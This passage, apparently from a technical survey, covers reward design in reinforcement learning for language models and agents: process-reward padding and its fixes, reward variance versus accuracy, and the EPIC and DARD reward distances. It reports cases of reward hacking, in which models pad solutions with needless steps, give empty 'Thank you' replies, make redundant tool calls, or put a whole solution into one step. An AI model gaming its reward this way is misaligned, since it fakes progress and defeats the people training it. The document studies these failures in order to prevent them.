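Gao and colleagues tried two obvious repairs. One subtracted a penalty that grew with each step, and the other divided the scores by the number of steps. In tests on solutions with added repetition, both could still give the repetitive version a higher return than the original.

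### Three remedies for padding

One remedy is to cap the scores so that a good step earns nothing and a bad one loses reward. For a threshold η, Gao and colleagues set the reward to

min(score − η, 0).

If η is 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.1 gets a reward of −0.8. Adding steps can then never raise the return. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that type computer commands. Its fixed rules penalise steps such as repeating a command for the third time in a row or printing a constant, and give no step a positive reward.

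Another remedy, which Gao and colleagues call Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The last step has no process reward because the answer check covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. When these rewards are added up from step k onwards, the later scores cancel:

(score_k − score_{k+1}) + (score_{k+1} − score_{k+2}) + … = score_k.

Each step except the last therefore has a return equal to its own score plus the reward for the answer, however many steps follow.

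This resembles potential-based shaping with the difference reversed. If the potential after each step were its score, with no discounting and a final potential of zero, shaping would reward step k with score_k − score_{k−1}. From step k onwards, these rewards sum to −score_{k−1}, which is already fixed when the model writes step k. By the shaping theorem, they cannot change which policy is best. Delta can, because its rewards from step k onwards sum to the score of step k itself, which the model still controls. With a reward of 5 for a correct answer, Delta favours a step that scores 1 point higher than an alternative, even if the alternative is up to 20 percentage points more likely to lead to the right answer.

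*Stop Summation* takes a third approach and values a solution by its worst step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) give every step up to and including the worst one a return equal to the worst score, and later steps a return of zero. In practice they use a smooth version that gives lower scores more weight.

Invented scores show how the methods differ. Suppose each real step scores 0.9, each needless step scores 0.98, and so does a one-step response that just says "Thank you". Leaving out the reward for the answer, the returns are:

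| Response | Sum | Capped at 0.9 | Delta | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five real steps | 4.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Five real steps, then ten needless ones | 14.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "Thank you" | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

All three remedies remove the gain from padding, but taking the worst step now ranks "Thank you" first, because every real step adds a risk of a low score. Cheng and colleagues saw this happen after 270 training steps with process rewards alone, when their model began to produce replies such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. Their reward model scored each step without access to later ones, so it could not detect that no solution would follow.

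### How much the remedies help

Gao and colleagues measured accuracy on a standard set of competition problems:

| Training reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 |
| Correct answer only | 30.6 |
| Correct answer and summed step scores | 11.2 |
| Correct answer and capped scores | 30.3 |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.7 |
| Correct answer, capping and Delta together | 31.4 |

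The 11.2 per cent comes from early in training, before performance deteriorated further. Capping and Delta prevented this collapse, but the step scores contributed little when a reliable answer check was available. The combination added less than 1 point to what the answer check achieved alone. Across six language models, it changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points when the models gave their most likely answer, and by +0.4 to +1.8 points when they sampled their answers at random.

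Cheng and colleagues report a larger benefit. They show how summing rewards fails in a nine-step attempt that has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some wrong. Their reward model gives bad steps negative scores, so the planning steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the calculation steps all have negative returns. Training on these returns teaches the model to plan and never calculate. Their method gives every step a negative return, and the first wrong step has the lowest, −0.32.

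In the main experiment, training with summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent. Worst-step training reached 49.3 per cent, about the same as training on answers alone (48.3 per cent). On one of the benchmarks, it matched the accuracy of answer-only training with about 30 per cent as many training steps.

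Combining worst-step scores with checked answers for a tenth of the problems gave the best result, 53.3 per cent, and also prevented the empty replies. A single benchmark, on which accuracy rose from 60 to 82.5 per cent, accounts for 4.5 points of the 5-point gain over answers alone. With two other starting models, the combination gained 3.8 and 2.7 points, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than 5 points.

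Every fix also changes what the model can exploit. For example, when Cheng and colleagues compared each response with the average score per step, solutions with many steps came out worse, and the model learned to put its whole solution into one enormous step. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added shaping term gives a policy something new to exploit.

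### Agents that take many turns

The case for step rewards should be stronger when a task takes dozens of actions, because a single final result then gives little information about any one of them. Recent experiments on agents, which are language models that use tools over many turns, partly support this.

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a model to edit film trailers. The model looked through the footage, used editing tools and produced a result that a program or a second model scored between 0 and 1. The researchers compared this outcome reward alone with two versions that added a language model's score for each turn. The weight on the turn scores stayed at 0.5 throughout training in one version, while in the other it stayed at 0.5 for the first 20 of 50 updates and then fell to zero over the next ten.

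With the fixed weight, the turn scores at first improved the agent's use of tools. Later the agent made redundant tool calls and its reasoning became too long. Its turn scores kept rising while it completed fewer tasks and its outcome scores fell. Decaying the weight to zero prevented most of this damage and preserved the early gains. The average outcome score was 0.284 before training, 0.413 with the outcome reward alone and 0.447 with the decaying weight.

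Most of the improvement came from the longest type of task, which involved adding sound and transitions and took more than 60 turns. On these tasks, the score was 0.201 with the outcome reward alone, 0.239 with the fixed weight and 0.293 with the decaying weight. On the three shorter types, the outcome reward alone did about as well as the alternatives. The result for the long tasks comes from only 26 test tasks, all graded by a language model, but it fits the reasoning about sparse rewards.

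The decaying weight works like the temporary shaping that Knox and colleagues proposed for driving. *RSPO* (2026) similarly uses step rewards to guide exploration and outcome rewards to set the final objective.

*Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) rewards a search agent at each turn for the change in the quality of its current answer. These changes add up to the total improvement, so making an answer worse and then restoring it earns no net reward. Replacing these rewards with one for the final answer lowered performance by an average of 3.9 per cent on questions that needed one fact and 15.2 per cent on questions that needed several.

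Step rewards that look sensible can also make an agent worse. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained an airline customer-service agent to look up bookings and change them. They gave a reward of 1 for exactly the right action, 0.3 for looking something up and 0.1 for other changes to the database, with small penalties for errors. The agent completed 58 per cent of test conversations before training and 54 per cent after it. When trained only on the final result, it completed 68 per cent.

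The researchers then examined 5,952 practice conversations and found that lookups were equally common in successful and failed ones. They cut the reward for lookups to zero and turned the reward for unneeded database changes into a penalty. With these and other adjustments, the agent's success rate rose to 69.5 per cent.

Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70 per cent of the 14-point gap between the runs with the original step rewards and those rewarded for the final result alone to different learning rates. That leaves about 4 points for the difference in rewards. The corrected rewards beat rewarding the final result alone by 1.5 points, or three conversations out of 200. Checking whether a rewarded action is associated with success is still a sensible precaution, and it needs no extra training.

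Some researchers avoid the problem with potentials. *SHAPE* (2026) rewards each segment of a model's reasoning for the gain in an estimated potential. *HarnessMDP* (2026) adapts potential-based shaping to language-model agents, but its experiments set the potential to zero everywhere, so they use only the reward for the final result.

### Accurate rewards that train slowly

A reward model that ranks every answer correctly can still be a poor one to train on. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* by distinguishing accuracy from reward variance. Accuracy is the share of pairs of answers that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Reward variance measures how widely the reward model's scores vary across the answers the language model currently tends to give.

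The speed of training depends on the distances between the scores, which don't affect accuracy as long as the order stays the same. Suppose a language model has three possible answers to a question. It gives the good one and the mediocre one about half the time each, and the terrible one almost never.

| Answer | True reward | Accurate reward model | Inaccurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
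| Mediocre | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Terrible | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The accurate reward model ranks all three pairs correctly, while the inaccurate one puts the terrible answer above the mediocre one. But the accurate model's scores for the two likely answers differ by only 0.01, which gives a variance of 0.000025, compared with 0.25 for the inaccurate model.

A simple policy-gradient method adjusts its preference for each answer in proportion to

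probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward).

Under the accurate reward model, the average reward is 0.995, so the push towards the good answer is 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025. Under the inaccurate one, the push is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, 100 times as strong. At a learning rate of 0.1, raising the probability of the good answer from 50 to 90 per cent takes about 66 updates with the inaccurate reward model and about 6,600 with the accurate one.

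Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. Low variance makes the training objective nearly flat, and they show that its slope cannot steepen quickly, which rules out a slow start followed by a sudden improvement. For any starting policy, they can construct a perfectly accurate reward model that trains the policy as slowly as they like, and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it quickly because it gives a very high score to one good answer.

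A reward model with perfect accuracy can still rank policies in the wrong order, because accuracy only concerns single answers. For example, one policy might always give the mediocre answer, while another gives the good answer half the time and the terrible answer the other half. Their true returns are 0.2 and 0.5, but the accurate reward model gives them 0.99 and 0.5. It reverses their order, so it is misspecified in the strict sense.

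A designer could try magnifying the small differences. DeepSeek's algorithm divides rewards by their spread within each group of attempts, which would give the two likely answers in the example the same push under either reward model. With a learned reward model, though, a difference of 0.01 may be mostly noise, and dividing by the spread would magnify that noise too.

Rescaling rewards does not help when every attempt has the same reward, as in Mendi and Bent's study of when a model should speak. This problem also limits outcome rewards. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of groups of 16 attempts contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 20 per cent, only 3 per cent of groups contain no success. An outcome reward therefore works best once a model can already solve some of its problems.

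To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models. An existing, high-quality reward model stood in for the true reward. They also made a perfectly accurate but low-variance version of it by squeezing its scores together without changing their order. These are three of the rewards they compared, with accuracy measured on the language model's own answers:

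| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward could work better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward model's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy. The negative correlation depends on including the squeezed model, which the researchers built to be slow, and they tested only a handful of models. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

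The advantage of high variance may not last. With longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall as the model exploited the reward's errors. Accuracy also matters more when a reward model only chooses between finished answers, as in the study by Lightman and colleagues. A perfectly accurate model is always best for this, however close its scores are.

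The best reward model also depends on which language model is being trained, because the variance of the rewards depends on the answers the language model tends to give. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four publicly available reward models and found that no single reward model was best for all of them. One reward model had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so those gains did not carry over to the true reward.

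## EPIC: measuring the distance between two reward functions

Accuracy compares two reward functions on one pair of answers at a time, while Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) compares them over a chosen set of transitions. Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC in 2020 as a distance that ranges from 0 to 1. They believed it was the first quantitative way to evaluate a reward function without training a policy.

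### What a distance should ignore

Subtracting one reward function from the other can make a faulty reward appear much closer to the true one than a correct reward is. In the two-room example, the true reward and ten times the true reward differ by an average of 4.5 per move, although an agent trained on the tenfold version learns exactly the right behaviour. The true reward and the faulty one differ only for staying in room 1, so their average difference is 0.25.

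A useful distance has to ignore changes that never affect the best policy. Gleave and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if some positive number λ and some potential Φ turn one into the other:

R_B(s, a, s') = λR_A(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

EPIC treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by positive scaling and potential-based shaping, which includes adding a constant to every reward. The shaping theorem implies that equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policies in every environment.

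Ignoring constants is safe only if runs never end or all last equally long. For example, the intersection reward in the driving audit penalizes every second on the road. EPIC would remove this penalty as a harmless constant unless the evaluator also included the state after a crash, where the penalty stops.

A metric is a distance that is zero only between identical objects. EPIC is a pseudometric because it must also be zero between equivalent reward functions, even when their values are quite different. Like a metric, it is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

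### Putting rewards in a standard form

EPIC starts with canonicalisation, which rewrites each reward function in a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

The evaluator chooses one distribution over states and another over actions. S and S' are independent draws from the first, A is a draw from the second, and E is the average over all such draws. The formula is easier to read if m(s) stands for the average reward for leaving state s and M for the average of m over all states:

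C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM.

Suppose a designer has shaped the reward with a potential Φ. Raising Φ(s) lowers m(s) and every reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting m(s) cancels the change. Raising Φ(s') by 1 raises the reward for entering s' by γ but lowers m(s') by 1, so adding γm(s') cancels the change. The last term removes a leftover constant. According to the researchers' presentation of the method, the average reward for leaving any state is zero in the standard form.

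The formula applies potential-based shaping to the original reward, with m as the potential, and adds a constant. The standard form therefore has the same optimal policies as the original reward.

In the two-room example, let both rooms be equally likely. The shaped reward, with a potential of 2 in room 1, gives an average of 1 for leaving room 0 and −1 for leaving room 1 (counting a choice to stay as leaving), so M is 0. Its value for moving from room 0 to room 1 becomes 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5. The full results are:

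| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both | Faulty reward | Its standard form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.375 |
| 0 → 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 → 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |

The true and shaped rewards have the same standard form. The faulty reward differs from the true one on only one move, but their standard forms differ on all four moves because the missing reward for staying in room 1 also lowers the averages.

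Gleave and colleagues calculate that if a reward is wrong by λ on a single transition, from x to x' by action a, the correction that canonicalisation adds changes by at most λ(1 + γp(x))p(a)p(x'). Here p is the probability of drawing each state or action. They therefore recommend broad distributions, which give each transition little weight.

### From correlation to distance

The second step measures how closely the two standard forms agree. It uses the Pearson correlation ρ, which is 1 if one set of values rises in exact proportion to the other, 0 if the two have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises. The evaluator calculates it over the coverage distribution, a chosen set of transitions with their frequencies, and converts it to a distance:

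D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71, and opposite ones 1. In the two rooms, with all four moves equally common, the standard forms of the true and faulty rewards have a correlation of 0.447, so their distance is 0.53.

The square root makes the triangle inequality hold. If we rescale each standard form to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the mean squared difference between two of them is 2 − 2ρ, which equals 4D². D is therefore half the straight-line distance between the rescaled rewards. Using 1 − ρ as the distance would violate the triangle inequality. For example, if A and C each have a correlation of 0.71 with B but none with each other, the distance from A to C would be 1, while the distances from A to B and from B to C would be 0.29 each, for a total of only 0.58.

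The square root also makes small differences look larger. A distance of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98, and 0.27 to 0.85.

Correlation alone ignores scale and added constants, but it needs canonicalisation to ignore shaping as well. Without canonicalisation, the shaped reward would be 0.38 from the true reward and the faulty one 0.46. If the potential in room 1 were 10 instead of 2, the shaped reward would be 0.49 away, farther than the faulty reward, even though the shaping is harmless.

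The distance changes smoothly as a reward gets worse, but the optimal policy can change suddenly. Suppose the faulty reward also gives x for staying in room 1. At x = 0.9, its distance from the true reward is 0.03 and staying is still optimal. The distance rises as x falls, reaching 0.29 at x = 1/3. Below that value, shuttling becomes optimal and regret jumps from 0 to 0.67, with no corresponding jump in the distance.

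The EPIC distance also depends on the coverage distribution. If the evaluator draws room 1 with probability 0.1 for both the current room and the next, staying in room 1 makes up 1 per cent of the moves, and the faulty reward is 0.17 from the true one. If the probability is 0.9, the distance is 0.94. The reward functions and the regret are the same in both cases.

### What a small distance guarantees

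Gleave and colleagues prove that a small enough distance limits regret. Let an agent follow the optimal policy for R_B when the right reward is R_A. Its regret under R_A is at most

16K‖R_A‖D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖ is the typical size of the rewards, the square root of the average squared reward over the coverage distribution. K measures how well the coverage distribution covers what the agents will do. At every time step, neither optimal policy may make any transition more than K times as often as that transition occurs in the coverage distribution.

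The proof first rescales both standard forms to size 1. Their average absolute difference over the coverage distribution is then at most 2D. If a policy makes each transition at most K times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution, the average difference per step is at most 2KD, so the policy's total returns under the two rewards differ by at most 2KD/(1 − γ).

Switching to the policy optimal for R_B can lower the return under R_A by at most twice that, because the old policy's return may be lower under R_B than under R_A, and the new policy's may be higher. Undoing the rescaling multiplies the result by at most 4‖R_A‖, because canonicalisation adds three terms to the reward, none larger than the reward's own typical size. Multiplying 2 × 2 × 4 gives the 16.

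In the two rooms with uniform coverage, each move has a frequency of 1/4. An optimal policy can make a move with certainty, so K is 4. The bound is 16 × 4 × 0.71 × 0.53 × 2, or about 48. The true regret is 0.67, and regret can't exceed 2 because returns under the true reward run from 0 to 2. The bound is therefore useful only at distances below 0.022. The reward with x = 0.9 is farther than that from the true reward, although it causes no regret.

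The bound is even looser for larger tasks. With uniform coverage, K can be as high as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 2,500 for a 25-cell grid with four actions. At γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the bound by 100. The version for continuous states requires rewards to change smoothly and replaces K with a measure of the distance between the policies' transitions and those in the coverage distribution.

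The theorem is more useful as a qualitative guarantee that the regret goes to zero as the distance does, in any environment whose transitions the coverage distribution includes. A training run shows the regret only in the environment where it takes place. K also compensates for thin coverage. When room 1 came up one time in ten, the distance fell from 0.53 to 0.17, but K rose from 4 to 100, so the bound increased.

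The proof also relies on the standard forms averaging zero over the coverage distribution, which holds if its states, actions and next states are drawn independently from the distributions used for canonicalisation. In ordinary runs, however, the next state depends on the current one. Skalse and colleagues note that using different distributions for the two steps breaks some of the theoretical results, and they also argue that the bound applies to the wrong kind of regret.

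EPIC has no matching lower bound, so a large distance doesn't guarantee any regret. Gleave and colleagues show that no distance between rewards can provide one for every environment. If the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, all policies have the same expected return, so regret is zero even between opposite rewards. A lower bound is possible only if the distance depends on the environment.

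### Two other ways to measure distance

Gleave and colleagues had no established measure to compare EPIC with, so they developed two. One of them, Episode Return Correlation (ERC), applies EPIC's distance formula to the returns of whole episodes. Researchers already plotted the returns of one reward function against those of another, and ERC summarizes such a plot as a number.

ERC ignores shaping only if all episodes start in the same state and either never end or all end in the same state. Take four equally common episodes in the two rooms, in which the agent starts in either room and either goes to room 1 and stays or shuttles. Their returns are:

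| Start | Behaviour | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 0 | Stay in room 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Room 0 | Shuttle | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Room 1 | Stay in room 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Room 1 | Shuttle | 0.67 | −1.33 |

Shaping has lowered both returns from room 1 by 2. The correlation is 0.67, so the ERC distance between these two equivalent rewards is 0.41. Shaping can also hide real differences. If a designer gives two unrelated rewards the same very large potential in one starting state, both returns depend mainly on where the episode starts, and the ERC distance approaches zero.

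The other baseline, Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC), searches for the reward function equivalent to R_A that is closest in value to R_B. It divides the difference between the two by the smallest difference between R_B and any reward equivalent to zero, so that the result doesn't depend on R_B's scale. NPEC ignores shaping by design, but the closest equivalent reward is hard to find. In all but small tasks, the researchers had to train a neural network to represent the potential, and the search could stop far from the best answer.

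NPEC also depends on the direction of comparison. Suppose an agent can only stay in its current state, which is equally likely to be either of two states, and there is no discounting, so shaping has no effect. R_A gives 0 in one state and 2 in the other, while R_B gives 1 in both. The multiple of R_A closest to R_B is half of R_A, which gives 0 and 1 and differs from R_B by 0.5 on average, so the distance from R_A to R_B is 0.5. The distance from R_B to R_A is 1, because no positive multiple of R_B differs from R_A by less than 1 on average.

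### Tests on hand-written rewards

On a 3 × 3 grid, EPIC gave a distance of 0 between a sparse reward and a rescaled, shaped version that looked very different. Path and Cliff, which share an optimal policy unless the floor is slippery, were 0.27 apart. For a robot that will only work on a dry floor, this is a false alarm, because EPIC measures how well two rewards agree regardless of whether their differences affect behaviour in this grid. NPEC gave similar results but separated the rewards less clearly. Its distances between the Penalty reward and the others were all between 0.98 and 1, while EPIC's ranged from 0.66 to 1.

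In PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the middle. The researchers compared a sparse reward for being near the middle, a shaped version of that reward, and a penalty for distance from the middle, some with a penalty for accelerating and some without. EPIC gave distances below 0.001 for the equivalent pairs. For one such pair, NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC gave 0.56, close to the 0.71 for unrelated rewards. NPEC failed because its search was inaccurate, and ERC failed because episodes started in random places.

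A rough EPIC calculation for 25 comparisons took 17 seconds, with 95 per cent confidence intervals no wider than 0.023. A more precise one took just under two hours, compared with 23 minutes for ERC and more than eight hours for NPEC. Training three policies on each of the five rewards would have taken about four hours. But EPIC looks up about 17 million reward values in the rough calculation and a billion in the precise one. That takes little compute if the reward is a formula but a lot if it is a large neural network, and a person could not provide that many values.

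ERC had one advantage over EPIC on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. When comparing a reward for running with one for backflips, ERC gave a lower distance if both favoured the same direction of travel, while EPIC gave about 0.71 regardless of direction. ERC's main weakness is its sensitivity to shaping, which didn't matter here because the Hopper rewards had similar shaping. An evaluator who hasn't seen how designers wrote the rewards can't assume the shaping will be similar.

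### Learned rewards in a maze

The most important test was whether the distance predicts how well a trained policy will do. The test used PointMaze, where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four reward functions from data generated with the true reward. They learned one by fitting a model to the reward values (regression) and another from preferences between short trajectories. They learned the other two with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert demonstrations. One of the AIRL rewards depended only on the state, and the other also depended on the action.

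They measured each reward's distance from the true one using three coverage distributions: runs of a policy that acts at random, runs of an expert policy, and runs that switch between the two with probability 0.05 at each step. They then trained nine new policies on each reward in the same maze and nine more in a test maze with the wall moved.

| Reward | Distance, random runs | Distance, expert runs | Distance, mixed runs | True return, training maze | True return, test maze |
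|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The two rewards at small distances trained good policies, and the two at large distances trained bad ones. This was also true in the test maze, even though all the distances came from runs in the training maze and a policy trained there would run into the test maze's wall. Distance and regret also rose and fell together when the researchers compared them at intermediate stages of learning each reward.

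The distance doesn't predict smaller differences in policy performance. The preference reward was farther from the true reward than the regression reward was, but it produced better policies in the test maze than either of them. The final results cover four learned rewards in two well-separated pairs, so they mainly show that EPIC can distinguish a good reward from a very bad one. The regression and preference rewards also had an advantage over AIRL, because they were trained on transitions from a coverage distribution, while AIRL was trained only on expert demonstrations.

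The AIRL reward that depends on actions has an EPIC distance above 0.71 from the true reward, so the two are negatively correlated in standard form. The policy that AIRL trained alongside this reward did well, so its rollouts would have hidden the problem. EPIC revealed it under all three coverage distributions, including the one from expert runs.

Changing the coverage distribution altered EPIC's distances for the learned rewards by less than a factor of two and left their order unchanged. The baselines were much more sensitive. The NPEC distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for the state-only AIRL reward as for the preference reward under random runs, but only twice as large under expert runs. For ERC, the ratio fell from 22 to 1.5.

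### The mirage

Gleave and colleagues then built a reward function, Mirage, designed to make their own measure fail. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot in the maze, far from the agent's starting point and on the other side of the wall. Near that spot, the agent receives more reward than it would at the real goal. A policy acting at random rarely gets there, and an expert heading for the goal is even less likely to.

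These are EPIC's distances from the true reward for Mirage and for the regression reward, including four coverage distributions that the researchers chose to be unsuitable:

| Source of transitions | Mirage | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of a random policy | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Runs of an expert policy | 0.00005 | 0.034 |
| Runs that mix the two | 0.397 | 0.026 |
| States and actions from random runs, combined independently | 0.042 | 0.128 |
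| Random numbers for positions, speeds and actions | 0.00006 | 0.398 |
| Random runs confined to a small square without the goal | 0.00003 | 0.705 |
| Runs of a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal | 0.00005 | 0.206 |

Under six of the seven, Mirage looks better than the regression reward, even though the regression reward trained good policies in both mazes. Only the mixed runs revealed Mirage's flaw. In those runs, the agent often got around the wall during expert stretches, then strayed from the route to the goal during random stretches, sometimes coming near the false goal.

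The estimate from random runs was also unstable, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.035, presumably because few of the sampled transitions came near the spot. A wide interval like this suggests that rare transitions may matter, but the interval for expert runs gave no sign of this, since its upper end was 0.00009.

Gleave and colleagues conclude that a coverage distribution should be broad but stay among plausible transitions. Expert runs are too narrow, and sampling with random numbers produces mostly impossible jumps, a problem that *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) later addressed. The advice is sensible but hard to apply to an unknown reward. The researchers could see that the mixed runs had found the false goal because they knew where it was. An evaluator who didn't know might reasonably have chosen random runs, which the researchers used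 for most of their other tasks, and then approved the reward.

Like the rollout method, EPIC does not detect differences in reward on unvisited transitions. But training did expose the flaw in Mirage. Policies trained on it had true returns of −30.4 in the training maze and −29.1 in the test maze, about as bad as those for the worst AIRL reward. An agent in training looks for high reward, so it may find a false goal that a fixed sample misses. This is a strong reason to use both EPIC and training, and Gleave and colleagues recommend reporting the results of both.

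Similar false goals can arise by accident. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from simulated preferences in a small world with two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent was supposed to stay in the inside room. The policy trained alongside the reward mostly did, so the preferences contained little information about the outside room, and the learned reward was sometimes high there for no reason. Some new policies trained on the learned reward did much better than the original policy, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five separately learned rewards reduced the false high values, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original.

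On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues found that giving the original policy more training improved its return but made the learned reward worse at training new policies. They suspect that the data came to consist mostly of good behaviour, so the reward gave little guidance to an untrained policy. An evaluator who used a coverage distribution of expert behaviour could miss this fault, because that distribution would also contain little poor behaviour.

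Later users have chosen coverage differently. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes half of its 2,000 observations from a random policy and half from one trained on the true reward, to avoid a skewed sample. This gives some of the breadth of the mixed runs, but because the two policies run separately, the sample may miss places that an agent reaches only by acting skilfully and then making a mistake. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) samples only the runs of a competent policy, which is the kind of coverage that made Mirage look almost perfect.

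The calculation is also much simpler when both rewards depend only on the state the agent enters. In that case, m(s) is the same for every state, so canonicalisation only subtracts a constant from each reward, and EPIC reduces to a correlation between the two sets of rewards. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses this shortcut to score how well models predict an agent's progress towards a goal described in words. The shortcut fails if either reward contains shaping, because shaping depends on the state the agent leaves as well as the one it enters.

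### Choosing skills by distance

When the right reward is known, EPIC can help find an existing policy that suits it. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel, 2022) used EPIC to choose among skills that a simulated robot arm had learned without training for a particular task. Each skill had its own reward function from that training. For a new task, the method searched for the skill whose reward was closest to the task's reward. The researchers sampled states uniformly from the arm's workspace, so the search needed no trials.

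On a target-reaching task, the skills chosen with EPIC scored 95.9 before any further training. A random skill scored 16.7, and the best of ten random skills, each tried out in the environment, scored 85.0. Trying ten evenly spaced skills did slightly better than EPIC, at 97.3. On a pushing task, the EPIC-based choice scored highest, at 80.2, while the methods that used trials scored between 72.1 and 75.4. EPIC avoided the trials with little or no loss in score, but only because the task reward was available as a formula.

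### When there is no true reward

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers distance measures particularly suitable when a dataset includes true rewards, which is rare outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest several uses for EPIC when the true reward is hard to obtain or missing.

If people can supply some true reward values but not millions of them, a benchmark's creators can fit a stand-in reward to those values and compare other reward functions with it. The triangle inequality limits the error this introduces. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is 0.10 from the stand-in, the learned reward is between 0.05 and 0.15 from the true one. The creators still need evidence that the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, and they have to use the same coverage distribution for every distance.

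Without any true reward values, researchers can still measure the distances between several learned rewards and group those that are close together. Gleave and colleagues argue that a large group is more likely to be right, because several methods or datasets have led to the same result. This is reasonable if the methods make independent mistakes, but methods that learn from the same people, or from data that omits the same part of the maze, may make the same error. People can also share a misunderstanding. More than half the designers in the Hungry-Thirsty study submitted a reward that misspecified the task.

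A group of similar rewards can still save work, because if researchers examine one reward model closely and find that it rewards the right things, the regret bound gives some assurance about the others. In practice the others would have to be extremely close to it, since even in the two-room example the bound is uninformative beyond a distance of 0.022. Finding an isolated reward may be more useful. A large distance between two rewards shows that they disagree somewhere in the sample, and the transitions where their standard forms differ most are good ones to show to a person.

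## DARD and SRRD: distances that avoid impossible or unseen transitions

EPIC's standard form uses the average reward for moving from each state to every other state, but many of those moves are impossible. A hand-written formula usually still gives a sensible value for them, but a learned reward may not. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The robot's real movements include nothing similar, so a neural network trained on them gives an arbitrary output. Requesting a model's output on an input unlike its training data is called an out-of-distribution query. The resulting errors affect the EPIC distance even though the robot can never make these moves.

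### Averages over possible moves

The paper proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which takes its averages over moves that a transition model predicts. A transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The standard form becomes:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')].

A is a random action, S' is a state the model predicts after s, and S'' is one it predicts after s'. The rest of the calculation is the same as EPIC's.

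Shaping still cancels. If a designer adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, the four terms change by these amounts on average:

| Term | Change due to shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γR(s', A, S'') | γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(s') |
| −R(s, A, S') | −γΦ(S') + Φ(s) |
| −γR(S', A, S'') | −γ²Φ(S'') + γΦ(S') |

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the changes add up to zero. They still do if the transition model is wrong, as long as every term uses the same predictions.

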